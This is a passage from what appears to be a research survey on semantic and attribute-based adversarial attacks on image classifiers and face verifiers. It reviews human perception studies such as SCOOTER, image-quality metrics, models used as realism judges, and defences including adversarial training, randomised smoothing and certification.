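Reconstruction alone lowers scores by about one percentage point. On Pascal VOC, a new material lowers them by a further 23 points and a new colour by less than three. The drop from a new material ranges from 14 to 32 points across models. On COCO, changes of weather and style do more harm on average than changes of material, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that all models are more vulnerable to material than to other changes of appearance holds only on Pascal VOC.

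Moving or shrinking an object lowered the average score by 1.2 to 3.5 points. The baseline was the original pictures instead of reconstructions, so some of the loss may come from the filled-in background.

Edits can change more than the named attribute. Yin and colleagues note that changing an object's material to wood can also turn it brown. Since changing the colour alone lowers performance so little, this side effect probably explains only a small part of the drop on Pascal VOC. The correct label is less certain, because people may disagree about whether a bird that now appears to be made of stone is still a bird or has become a statue.

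Filtering may also hide real failures. The program uses a separate segmentation model to find pixels where the editing may have gone wrong. It excludes a pixel if that model's loss is more than twice, or less than half, the average for the class in real photographs. A pixel can have a high loss because the editor edited it badly, or because a well-made wooden bus is hard to recognise. Removing both kinds of pixel makes the models being tested look more robust than they are.

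Bad weather in real photographs can be much harder for a model than these edits. A segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, scored 70.5% on that collection. On photographs from another collection, it scored 58.7% in fog, 44.2% in both rain and snow, and 18.9% at night. The two collections may also differ in their streets and cameras, so weather may not explain the whole drop.

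### Average errors and worst cases

A test with plain edits measures an average. If G is the editor, the effect of changing an attribute from a to a′ over N photographs is

(1/N) Σₙ (1[f(G(xₙ, a′)) is wrong] − 1[f(G(xₙ, a)) is wrong])

The result estimates how many more mistakes the model would make if the attribute changed in the ordinary way. *LANCE* (2023), an earlier method that edits photographs by changing their descriptions, also uses the average drop in accuracy to measure sensitivity to an attribute. But it compares the edited pictures with the original photographs, so its measure also includes mistakes caused by damage the editor does to the image.

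An optimised attack looks for a single failure among all the pictures the attacker may submit. Its success rate doesn't show how common such failures are, and it can make every attribute look equally dangerous. At the looser threshold, for example, SemanticAdv's results are near-perfect and so barely differ between attributes. The results of Yin and colleagues' plain edits do differ between attributes, and someone choosing training data could use that information.

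Plain edits are a poor guide to security for the same reason. An attacker would search for a picture that works instead of submitting an average one. The verifiers that matched at most four of 1,280 portraits after plain edits matched all 1,280 after the search.

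## Whether people see the right label and a plausible image

An attack that always fools the verifier still fails if people no longer see an ordinary photograph of the same person. Only people can judge this, and their answers depend on what researchers ask them.

### Four questions

| Question | What a good result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Label preservation | Whether the picture looks real |
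| Is it a real photograph? | Plausibility | Whether it still shows what the original showed |
| Has someone altered it? | Imperceptibility | Whether the label is still right |
| Which of these two looks better? | The altered picture looks about as good as the other one | Whether either picture looks real |

An image can pass one of these tests and fail another. Viewers can easily recognize a car on a purple road and still see that the image was edited. A diffusion model can produce a flawless portrait of the wrong person. Viewers who see a black-haired and a blonde version of the same portrait side by side notice the difference at once, but may prefer each version half the time. They would also split evenly if they saw no difference, so a preference near 50% does not show that the change is imperceptible.

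An attribute attack may only need to produce a plausible image. For example, an attack might change the hair in a portrait from black to blonde. A clerk checking the portrait for a new account has no original to compare it with, so the blonde hair raises no suspicion as long as the picture looks ordinary. Making the edit imperceptible matters more when the clerk must reject every edited photograph.

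### Labels and votes for "real"

In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used separate experiments to test whether people saw the right label and whether the images looked realistic. Their attack searches the inputs of the image generator StyleGAN, changing either the "style" values, which control features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, or the "noise" values, which control fine detail.

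The labelling experiment used 2,400 images with altered noise and 2,400 with altered style, showing ten types of scene as well as cars and cats. For each image, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, chose a label from a list. The majority vote was correct for 99.7% of the images with altered noise and 98.7% of those with altered style, or 99.2% overall.

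In the other experiment, workers decided whether each image was real or generated. They judged 74.7% of StyleGAN's unattacked images to be real, compared with 74.3% of the images with altered noise and 70.8% of those with altered style. With 2,400 images per group, chance could easily explain the 0.4-point difference but probably not the 3.9-point one. The attack therefore makes StyleGAN's images look only slightly less realistic. Workers also judged 2,400 real photographs, but the paper doesn't report those results, so we don't know how the attacked images compare with real photographs.

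Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a gender classifier with generated faces, and noticed that the attack sometimes made women's faces more masculine or removed men's beards. People might well change the gender they assign to such faces, but the labelling experiment covered only scenes, cars and cats.

### Choosing between two pictures

Bhattad and colleagues asked workers to pick the more realistic of two images, one altered and one not, after seeing the pair for three seconds. They used 200 altered images per attack, and at least ten workers judged each pair. In total, 598 workers completed at least one round. The preference score is the share of an attack's appearances in which workers chose the altered image:

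| Attack | Average largest pixel change | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack with a small budget | 0.051 | 0.497 |
| The same attack, enlarged | 0.21 | 0.355 |
| The same attack, enlarged further | 0.347 | 0.332 |
| cAdv, the colour attack, at its best setting | 0.425 | 0.476 |
| tAdv, the texture attack | 0.198 | 0.433 |

cAdv changes pixels more than the enlarged noise does, yet workers preferred its images far more often. The kind of change clearly matters more than its size here.

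The averages combine widely different scores for different image subjects. For cAdv with hints from four colour clusters, the preference score was 0.65 for mergansers (a kind of duck) and 0.30 for photocopiers. The small-budget pixel attack had an even wider range, from 0.75 for mergansers to 0.27 for photocopiers. This attack adds only faint noise, so its merganser score should have been near 0.5 if each altered image had appeared next to its own original.

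Bhattad and colleagues report 600 different pairs per attack, but 200 altered images can form only 200 pairs with their own originals, so many pairs probably showed two unrelated photographs. Workers may then have chosen the photograph whose subject they found more believable. That would pull an attack's average towards 0.5 even if its changes were visible. The test could still detect severe damage, as the scores for enlarged noise show.

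Qiu and colleagues ran a similar study on labelled attributes. Participants saw an original portrait and an attacked one for two seconds, in random order, and then had unlimited time to choose the more "reasonably-looking" one. Five people judged each attacked image, and each participant could do at most 50 trials. The study collected 2,620 judgements from 77 participants.

SemanticAdv's images won 39.14% of these comparisons, and images with Carlini and Wagner's pixel noise won 30.27%. Both attacks had to reach the very strict distance of 0.30, at which the pixel noise becomes visible. SemanticAdv's share rose to 45.42% when it was held only to the ordinary 0.1% threshold, so a stronger attack made the portraits look worse.

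These results support the claim that SemanticAdv looks better than pixel noise at the same strength. They don't show how much of its remaining disadvantage comes from the search, because participants did not judge StarGAN's plain edits. StarGAN's usual blur or an unflattering hair colour could also have reduced its votes.

Researchers still use paired designs. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) describes an attack on systems that recommend products partly from their pictures. In its study, 100 volunteers saw 50 pairs of images for five seconds per pair. A score near 0.5 shows only that the volunteers did not favour altered or unaltered images, but the paper treats it as evidence that people cannot tell them apart.

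### The design of SCOOTER

Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER to ask directly whether a single picture looks altered. In the 2024 prototype, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024), in *How Real Is Real?*, planned to recruit 690 people per attack and have them answer on a slider from −100 to +100. The full version, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses a five-point scale and needs far fewer people:

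| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −2 | Definitely modified |
| −1 | Probably modified |
| 0 | Unsure |
| +1 | Probably real |
| +2 | Definitely real |

Participants must first pass two checks. They have to read five colour-blindness test images correctly, because many of the attacks change colours. Then, after an explanation of common edits, they have to find the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Fazlija and colleagues made these practice edits by hand so that participants would not learn to recognise a particular attack.

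The main task has 106 images: 50 real photographs, 50 altered ones and six attention checks. Three of the checks are heavily corrupted photographs that anyone should call modified. The other three contain a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Participants who fail two or more checks are excluded. About 600 people accepted invitations to the first six experiments, and 346 remained after screening. They gave 34,600 ratings, half of them for real photographs.

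The photographs come from a cleaned set of 2,966 ImageNet images. Each shows exactly one ImageNet object, has no visible editing, and is classified correctly and with high confidence by the classifier under attack. Participants saw random selections that did not necessarily include the original of an altered image, so a change noticeable only beside the original does not count against the attack.

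The test is strict, however, because participants were told to look for edits and given unnatural colouring and unusually sharp edges as signs. Someone scrolling past the same picture would probably notice less. The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 29, and used their own screens.

### Testing whether two averages are close enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that real and altered images have the same average rating, then checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A nonsignificant result can't establish that the images look alike, because the study might have been too small to detect a difference.

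SCOOTER uses an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the averages differ by a meaningful amount, and the data have to rule this out. Let Δ be the average rating of real images minus that of altered ones. With a margin of 0.2, the test has to reject two claims:

- Δ is −0.2 or lower, which would mean that altered images look clearly more real.
- Δ is 0.2 or higher, which would mean that real images look clearly more real.

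If D is the measured difference and SE its standard error (the typical size of its random error), the two test values are

t₁ = (D + 0.2) / SE

t₂ = (0.2 − D) / SE

Both have to exceed about 1.7 in a study with 50 participants. Suppose D is 0.05. With a standard error of 0.05, the values are 5 and 3, so the attack passes. With a standard error of 0.15, they are about 1.7 and 1, so it fails, although the measured difference is the same. Failing an equivalence test therefore does not by itself prove a difference. (SCOOTER calculates D and SE with a statistical model that allows for each person rating many images.)

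To set the margin, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments. The groups' average ratings of real photographs ranged at most from 0.75 to 1.11, about 0.18 either side of the midpoint, which the researchers rounded to 0.2. The margin is therefore based on how much ratings vary between groups, not on how large a change people would overlook in practice.

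### The results

Fazlija and colleagues tested three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks. The colour attacks were Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation shift, cAdv, and Natural Color Fool (NCF), which takes its colours from realistic scenes. The diffusion attacks were AdvPP, ACA and the older of the two attacks called DiffAttack. All six were untargeted and had full access to the victim model, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255.

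A seventh experiment, with 50 more people, tested GA-DMI-FSA. This attack is designed for transfer and had no access to the victim.

| Attack | Success against the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
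| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

None of the seven attacks passed the equivalence test. The size of the gaps, rather than the failed test, shows that people noticed the changes. Even the smallest gap is five times the margin, so t₂ is negative for every attack and adding participants would probably not change the outcome. All seven would also have failed with a margin of 0.9, which is more than four times as wide.

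Real photographs had average ratings well below +2 in every experiment, since old, grainy or badly lit pictures can look edited too. Their ratings were lower in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, where the altered images were harder to spot and people took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 to 19 in the other four of the first six experiments. The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is therefore a better measure than the rating of altered images alone.

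Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the classifier does not correlate with imperceptibility, but their figures suggest a trade-off. The two least visible attacks have the lowest success rates, and the most visible attack has the highest. Across all seven attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and gap is 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, seven attacks is a small sample, and ACA is an exception, with a fairly high success rate but a moderate gap.

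ACA also shows why realism ratings can't replace asking people to label the images. According to Fazlija and colleagues, it produces new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals and often depict the main object abstractly. People might not give such a picture its original label. Participants in the SCOOTER experiments did not label the images, so the experiments test the imperceptibility condition in SCOOTER's definition but not semantic preservation.

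### Why cAdv did well in one study and badly in another

In the study by Bhattad and colleagues, workers chose cAdv's images almost as often as real ones. In SCOOTER, the average rating of cAdv's images was close to "definitely modified". The settings do not explain this, because Fazlija and colleagues used the ones that Bhattad and colleagues recommend. Several other differences could:

- **Time.** Workers saw each pair for three seconds. SCOOTER had no time limit, and participants in the cAdv experiment spent about six seconds on each single image.
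- **The question.** Choosing the more realistic of two images forces a guess. SCOOTER's participants could give a low rating to every image that looked edited, and the instructions had told them to watch for odd colours.
- **The images.** Bhattad and colleagues used photographs from ten classes, while SCOOTER's set covers almost all of ImageNet's 1,000. If many pairs in the earlier study did show unrelated photographs, the choice of subject also blurred the comparison.
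- **The victim.** cAdv could make an ordinary ResNet-50 give a chosen wrong answer almost every time. Against the adversarially trained one, it caused any error in only 30.8% of attempts, so it probably had to use stronger colours.

Fazlija and colleagues suspect two causes, that the attacked model was adversarially trained and that the original papers printed favourably selected sample pictures. To check whether their results depend on which model was attacked, they showed the altered images to four ordinary classifiers. How realistic an image looked to people had almost no correlation with how many of the four it fooled (between −0.16 and 0.08, depending on the attack). But all the images came from attacks on the adversarially trained model, so the check can't show how visible the alterations would have been if the attacks had needed to fool only an ordinary one.

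A direct test would be to show people each of SCOOTER's cAdv images paired with its original for three seconds, and to show SCOOTER's participants the images from Bhattad and colleagues. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to think cAdv can look natural when the classifier is easy to fool and the viewer has little time.

### What this means for edited faces

SCOOTER tested colour and diffusion attacks on photographs of objects, animals and scenes. Its results show that researchers can claim for years, on weak evidence, that an attack is invisible. None of the attacks moved an image towards a labelled attribute such as eyeglasses or blonde hair, so the results do not show that people would notice that kind of edit.

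For labelled attributes, the best available human evidence is still the study by Qiu and colleagues, in which 77 participants viewed images for two seconds each. A SCOOTER experiment on faces could compare real portraits of blonde people, ordinary blonde edits and adversarial blonde edits. The difference between the two kinds of edit would measure how the adversarial search affects people's judgements.

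*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes an attack that changes the lighting in portraits to disrupt face-swapping programs. Participants viewed single images for two seconds each, on the same monitor in the same room, then had ten seconds to score each image's artefacts from 1 to 5. Each person rated 25 originals and 25 images from each of three attacks. Participants found the lighting attack's artefacts less noticeable than those of the other two. A low artefact score does not show that people still recognise the person.

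*How Private is Private?* (2026) compared twelve methods that alter faces to hide identity, using both people and recognition software. How often people still saw the same person correlated only weakly (−0.247) with how often the method defeated the software at a fixed false accept rate. With twelve methods, a correlation that weak is hard to distinguish from no relationship. A rejection by a face verifier is therefore poor evidence about whether people still recognise the face.

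In the same study, methods that kept faces recognisable to people also produced more natural-looking faces, with a correlation of 0.89. No method brought the same-person rate below 0.5 while keeping people's scores for preserved attributes above 0.7. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to hide a face from people, but less so for an attacker who wants people to recognise the face and only the software to fail.

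### Image-quality metrics

A SCOOTER experiment costs about £215 per attack, so a reliable automatic measure would be useful. Fazlija and colleagues compared several automatic measures with their human ratings.

One group of metrics compares whole collections of images. The Fréchet distance, on which FID is based, compares the features that a neural network extracts from each collection:

FD = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

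Here m₁ and m₂ are the average features of the real and altered images, C₁ and C₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The table compares the distance with the human results and with TOPIQ, a metric that scores each altered image against its original. The image counts follow from the success rates.

| Attack | Gap in human ratings | Successful images | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | TOPIQ (higher is better) |
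|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | About 240 | 1,865 | 0.359 |
| ACA | 1.87 | About 1,270 | 793 | 0.278 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 1.98 | About 420 | 1,329 | 0.458 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | About 1,340 | 696 | 0.391 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | About 910 | 548 | 0.299 |
| NCF | 2.72 | About 2,730 | 147 | 0.346 |

The Fréchet distance ranks NCF best and AdvPP worst, the reverse of the human result. A combined score from eight metrics also puts NCF first. Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence that such metrics do not match human perception.

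The disagreement may also come from the different numbers of images. The Fréchet distance tends to come out too high when one collection is small, and 240 images cannot contain the same mix of subjects as 2,966 photographs. NCF succeeded on almost every photograph, so its collection has nearly the same subjects as the real one. Smaller collections mostly have larger distances. Comparing equal numbers of images made from the same photographs would show how much of the disagreement remains, but the distance as calculated here does not indicate what people notice.

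Metrics for single images avoid this problem but do little better. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 metrics that compare an altered image with its original. TOPIQ had the highest correlation with human ratings for four of the six attacks. Its rank correlation was 0.46 for the hue and saturation shift and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. No other metric did reliably better.

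Metrics that compare an altered image with the original are also a problem for attribute attacks, because the requested change counts as damage. *How Private is Private?* found no detectable relationship between LPIPS, a common metric of this type, and how natural the altered faces looked to people.

### Models as judges

Fazlija and colleagues also gave SCOOTER's instructions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to rate each image on the same scale. Rating all 2,966 versions of the photographs by one attack would cost about $4.90. GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of real photographs and negative ratings to these shares of altered images:

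| Attack | Images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|
| NCF | 94.7% |
| cAdv | 90.2% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 89.1% |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% |
| ACA | 61.4% |
| AdvPP | 29.5% |

GPT-4o reliably flagged four of the six attacks. It did worst on AdvPP, which people also found hardest. People still gave AdvPP's images a negative average rating (−0.52), while GPT-4o gave them a positive one (0.50). GPT-4o can therefore reject obviously visible attacks without a study with people, but any attack it accepts still needs one.

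Models can disagree widely about the same edits. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used models to judge photographs with artificial bad weather, a named attribute. GPT-4o accepted 72.2% of the edited pictures and 91.9% of real bad-weather photographs. A Gemini model accepted 43.8% and 99.4%, respectively. Gemini separated edited from real pictures much better, but it would be too strict a substitute for human judges of plausibility if people found some of the pictures it rejected believable.

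Newer models have the same difficulty. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested how well models detect generated faces. GPT-5.2 did best, with 78.8% accuracy on single images. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing when it saw a real photograph beside the generated one. Its detection of images made by Gemini still reached 100% after their watermarks were removed, which the study attributes to the model recognising its own artefacts. A judge from the same family as the image editor could therefore reject pictures because of traces that people would not see.

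The opposite error is also possible. *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) describes an attack that adds clouds or haze to satellite images. For one such image, 21 of 30 people (70%) said the haze looked artificial, compared with 19 of 37 votes (51%) from a group of models. This suggests that the models were more lenient, but with so few votes the difference could be due to chance, and another image might give a different result.

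These studies used different pictures and questions, so they can't show whether newer models would match people better than GPT-4o did on SCOOTER's images. Fazlija and colleagues have published the images and all the human ratings, so researchers could test any new model directly.

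## Training and certifying models against attribute changes

A defender can train a model on edited images or try to prove that no edit within a stated range changes the model's prediction. Both approaches require defining which edits to include, and a pixel budget is rarely a useful way to do so.

### Training against a pixel budget

Qiu and colleagues found early evidence that ordinary adversarial training does not protect models against attribute changes, such as new hair in a portrait, which far exceed its pixel budgets. An adversarially trained model kept 46.7% accuracy under projected gradient descent, the kind of attack such training prepares it for, but only 10% under SemanticAdv. The test did not match the two attacks for size, so SemanticAdv's larger changes may explain much of the gap.

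The detector AMI, a defence designed around attributes, did no better. It finds the units in a face-recognition network that respond to facial attributes, builds a second version of the network that relies on them more heavily, and flags images on which the two disagree. When set to flag 10% of clean images, it caught 8% of SemanticAdv's images, slightly fewer than flagging 10% of all images at random would have caught. AMI also caught only 12% of images with Carlini and Wagner's pixel noise, so its failure was not specific to attribute attacks.

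### Training on edited faces

*StyleAT* presents a defence of the same name that trains face verifiers on images from BoundStyle, the dodging attack that searches StyleGAN3's latent space. Adversarial training needs fresh attack images throughout, so the attack has to be fast. BoundStyle takes 8.3 seconds per image, while DiffPrivate, a diffusion-based attack, takes 79.1.

BoundStyle applies projected gradient descent to the change δ in a portrait's latent code. If g is the gradient of the similarity to another photograph of the same person, each step is

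δ ← δ − α · g / ‖g‖∞

where α is the step size. Whenever ‖δ‖2 exceeds the limit β, the program scales δ back to length β.

StyleAT starts from an existing verifier and 52,269 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person. For every batch it does the following:

1. It runs BoundStyle for three steps with β = 3, instead of the 30 steps that a full attack uses.
2. It adds pixel noise of up to 24/255 to the edited faces with two steps of projected gradient descent.
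3. It compares each clean, edited and noisy face with another photograph of the same person (p) and with the most similar face of someone else in the batch (n).
4. It updates the verifier to reduce a weighted sum of the losses on the three kinds of face.

For a face a, the loss is

max(0, sim(n, a) − sim(p, a) + μ)

where sim is the similarity of two embeddings and μ is a margin. With a margin of 0.2, a face that has similarity 0.6 to its own subject and 0.5 to a stranger gives a loss of 0.1. The loss reaches zero once the gap between the two similarities is at least 0.2.

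The second step includes noise because DiffPrivate seems to hide pixel patterns in its edits. JPEG compression and similar filters weaken DiffPrivate considerably but barely affect BoundStyle. Training with the noise raised a verifier's accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 percentage points. Against BoundStyle, whose edits contain no pixel noise, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.9.

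The table shows how often a ResNet verifier still matched an edited portrait to its subject when the attacker had full access to the verifier. LFW and VGG-Face are collections of photographs that StyleAT did not use for training. The second column comes from a study in which 181 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person.

| Limit β | People | LFW, undefended | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, undefended | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
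|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | About 85% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 93.5% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| 1.5 | 57.3% | 83.8% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 48.2% | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |

StyleAT helped at every limit without lowering this verifier's accuracy on clean photographs. The gains on LFW are clear at β = 1.5 and above. On VGG-Face, with only 156 pairs, the confidence intervals overlap.

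At every limit, even the undefended verifier matched edited faces to their subjects more often than people did. At β = 2, most people no longer saw the same person, so a verifier that rejects such a face is not clearly wrong. *StyleAT* calls the highest limit a stress test for this reason, but the defence also trains at that limit. It may therefore teach the verifier to accept faces that most people would call a different person. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of error in digit classifiers trained against large pixel budgets.

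That error could help impostors fool a verifier. The tests cover only dodging, and the false positive rate of 1% was set on unaltered photographs. Testing the trained verifiers against an impersonation attack would show whether their tolerance for edited faces also makes it easier to pass as someone else.

Much of the protection also disappears when the attacker has the defended model. Under the strongest DiffPrivate attack on LFW, an undefended RepVGG verifier matched 38.0% of pairs. After StyleAT training, it matched 88.9% when the attacker prepared the images on the undefended version, but 50.0% when the attacker had the trained version. StyleAT takes about four days on eight graphics processors for each verifier, plus about nine processor-days to prepare the training photographs.

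Other defences gave mixed results. DiffPure raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points but lowered it against BoundStyle by up to 6 points. Training on faces covered with adversarial patches also helped against DiffPrivate but mostly hurt against BoundStyle.

### A budget in another space

Like a pixel budget, β reduces every kind of change to one number, although nearby codes at least decode to faces instead of static.

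To see how the attack changes faces, *StyleAT* applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the changes that BoundStyle made at β = 3. The five main directions include ageing, a mixture of lighting and nose shape, a younger look, head pose and face width. These names come from looking at the five faces that moved furthest along each direction.

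The same limit β applies to turning the head, which should not change a face verifier's decision, and to widening the face, which may make it look like someone else's. A defence against changes to named attributes would need a separate limit for each, such as a wide one for lighting and a narrow one for face width.

### What a certificate guarantees

StyleAT's results come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within a stated set. For an image x, an editor G and a range A of attribute settings, it guarantees that

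f(G(x, a)) = f(x) for every a in A

The guarantee usually covers a single image, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the model is right and the proof succeeds. When a proof fails, the model may still be safe on that image, because most methods use conservative approximations.

Testing many values of a continuous attribute doesn't prove that a model is robust to the values in between. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of an attacker who tests a million rotation angles between 0° and 90°. If the attack fails at 30° and at the next angle, 30.00009°, it might still succeed somewhere between them. Testing can prove robustness to whole-pixel shifts, because a program can check all of them.

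### Adding the edit to the network

Existing verification programs calculate how much a network's output can change when its inputs vary within given ranges. Semantify-NN, a method by Mohapatra and colleagues, performs the edit in extra layers placed before the classifier, so the enlarged network's input is the size of the edit instead of the pixels.

For brightness, the layer adds b to every pixel value x and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. With ReLU(z) = max(0, z), a standard operation in neural networks, this is

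x′ = ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x + b − 1)

A picture with two pixels shows why this helps. Let their values be 0.3 and 0.6, and let the classifier be right as long as

s = x₂ − x₁ − 0.2

is positive. For the original, s is 0.1. Now allow b to vary from −0.1 to 0.1.

- **Separate pixel ranges.** The first pixel can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 and the second from 0.5 to 0.7. The lowest possible score is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the proof fails.
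- **The added layer.** Both pixels move by the same b, so s = (0.6 + b) − (0.3 + b) − 0.2 = 0.1 for every b, and the proof succeeds.

The first calculation fails because it includes pictures in which one pixel gets brighter while the other gets darker, which no change of brightness can produce.

Hue and rotation need more complicated layers. For a classifier of German traffic signs, using a separate range for each pixel certified an average hue shift of about 5°. The added layers raised this to 46°, and dividing the range into smaller parts raised it to 139°. A grid search found errors at 143° on average, so the final bound is close to the largest possible. These averages are over 200 images, each with a randomly chosen output target.

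Rotation is harder to certify because each pixel's value changes abruptly as the picture turns. The program certifies half a degree at a time and divides each half-degree into 100 parts. On traffic signs, it certified rotations up to 31.5°, and the network made errors at 33.4°. On CIFAR-10, one network had a certified range of 10.7° and made errors at 30.8°, which leaves about 20° undecided.

The certificate doesn't establish that the answer *should* stay the same. Colour is part of a traffic sign's meaning, and a hue shift of 139° turns red into a bluish green. People have to judge whether a sign still has its original label after such a change.

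### Voting over random edits

Randomised smoothing can handle much larger networks, because it needs only their answers. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, edits each by a random amount, and returns the most common answer. If the edits follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the answer is certain to stay the same for any edit smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Ψ(p_A) − Ψ(p_B))

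Here p_A is a lower bound on the winning answer's share of the vote, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Ψ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve.

Suppose the edits shift a picture sideways with σ = 5 pixels, and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Then Ψ(0.9) = 1.28 and Ψ(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 2.5 × 2.56 = 6.4 pixels. If an attacker shifts the picture by less than 6.4 pixels, the centre of the random shifts moves, but the new distribution overlaps the old one too much for the majority to change. The program estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, often set at 0.1%.

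The calculation relies on two shifts adding up to a third. Many edits don't combine so neatly. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate such edits and add extra noise inside it, which makes a similar calculation possible. They also correct for the imitation's error. If it differs from the real edit by less than ε, the true radius is greater than

R(1 − Aε)

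where A depends on the imitating network. If Aε is 0.1, a radius of 5 shrinks to 4.5.

On CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues certified 82.5% of images against changes of up to 0.4 in brightness and contrast, 65.6% against rotations of up to 10°, 45.3% against pixelation and 25.0% against defocus blur. An attack that changed brightness lowered accuracy to 9.6% for an ordinary network and 85.9% for the smoothed one, just above the certified 82.5%.

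### Certificates in latent space

A program can blur a photograph exactly, but it needs a generative model to change hair colour or add eyeglasses. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) certify a straight line between two latent codes. Their method, ApproxLine, follows the line through the decoder and then an attribute detector.

ReLU layers bend the line into many short segments. Tracking all of them exactly soon exhausts memory, so ApproxLine replaces groups of segments with boxes that contain them. Each segment or box keeps a weight, its share of the original line. In a small example from the paper, a box with weight 0.6 lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, while a segment with weight 0.4 crosses it. Counting only the box proves that the answer is right for at least 60% of the line.

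Mirman and colleagues took one portrait and added up to twice the latent direction for a moustache. They proved that an attribute detector's output stays the same along the whole line for 30 of the 40 CelebA attributes, including "bald" and "young". The output for "no beard" changes on part of the line, and the probability that it matches the original at a randomly chosen point is between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

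That bound is very precise, but it describes an average, and an attacker doesn't choose points at random. The detector's answer changes on almost 16.5% of the line, and the attacker needs only one such point. The error may also be the decoder's rather than the detector's, since the decoder may have drawn a beard along with the moustache. Mirman and colleagues note that one can test a detector with a trusted generator or a generator with a trusted detector, but if neither is trusted, the proof shows only how far the two agree.

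AuditAI, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' system, starts its proof from the latent code of an encoder shared by the classifier and the generative model, so it doesn't have to calculate bounds through a decoder. The classifier is also trained to be easy to certify. The table gives the share of test faces for which AuditAI could not prove that an eyeglasses detector would answer correctly when the code for one attribute varied by up to ε.

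| Attribute that varies | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose | 1% | 20% | 37% | 48% |
| Expression | 1% | 13% | 29% | 58% |

An auditor could list these results with the model, so a user can encode a new photograph and check whether its pose is within the tested range.

### Certificates from 2026

Several newer methods try to avoid relying on a generator or a fixed list of edits. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) takes the 500 training images nearest to a photograph and measures how they vary. It then smooths with random noise that is large in directions where these neighbours differ a lot and zero where they don't differ. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends r√λ in a direction where the neighbours have variance λ, with r = σΨ(p_A).

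On 100 CelebA faces, a smile detector had these certified accuracies:

| Noise level σ | Equal noise in every direction | Noise shaped by the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 92% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 86% |

The certified regions in the two columns differ in size. In the first column, σ is the amount of pixel noise, while in the second it multiplies the variation among the neighbours, which is zero in most directions. The shaped region therefore has no thickness in those directions, and the guarantee doesn't cover even a tiny change along them.

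The region is also small compared with the differences between real faces. With 100 votes, even a unanimous result gives r of only about 1.5σ. At σ = 1, that is about a fifteenth of the distance between a typical neighbour and the average of the 500, which is about 22 units on the same scale. The certificate's directions also have no names, so it can't be read as a guarantee about glasses or hair.

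A more basic problem is that Niazi and colleagues keep the original image's noise pattern when they certify the images around it, but a deployed system would receive only the altered image. It would have to find that image's neighbours, which could give a different noise pattern and a different answer.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) specifies the attribute with two prompts that differ in one word, for example by filling in "a photo of a {attribute} class" with two different descriptors. It then certifies the parts of the path between the prompts where the model's answer stays the same. The method needs no image editor, but if the prompts differ in more than the intended attribute, the path can include unintended changes. The method therefore also compares the text-based change with a visual version of it.

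*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) studies classifiers that identify concepts in an image, then use them to choose a label. One of its certificates gives the number of concepts that can flip without changing the label. Another covers noise in a generator's latent space.

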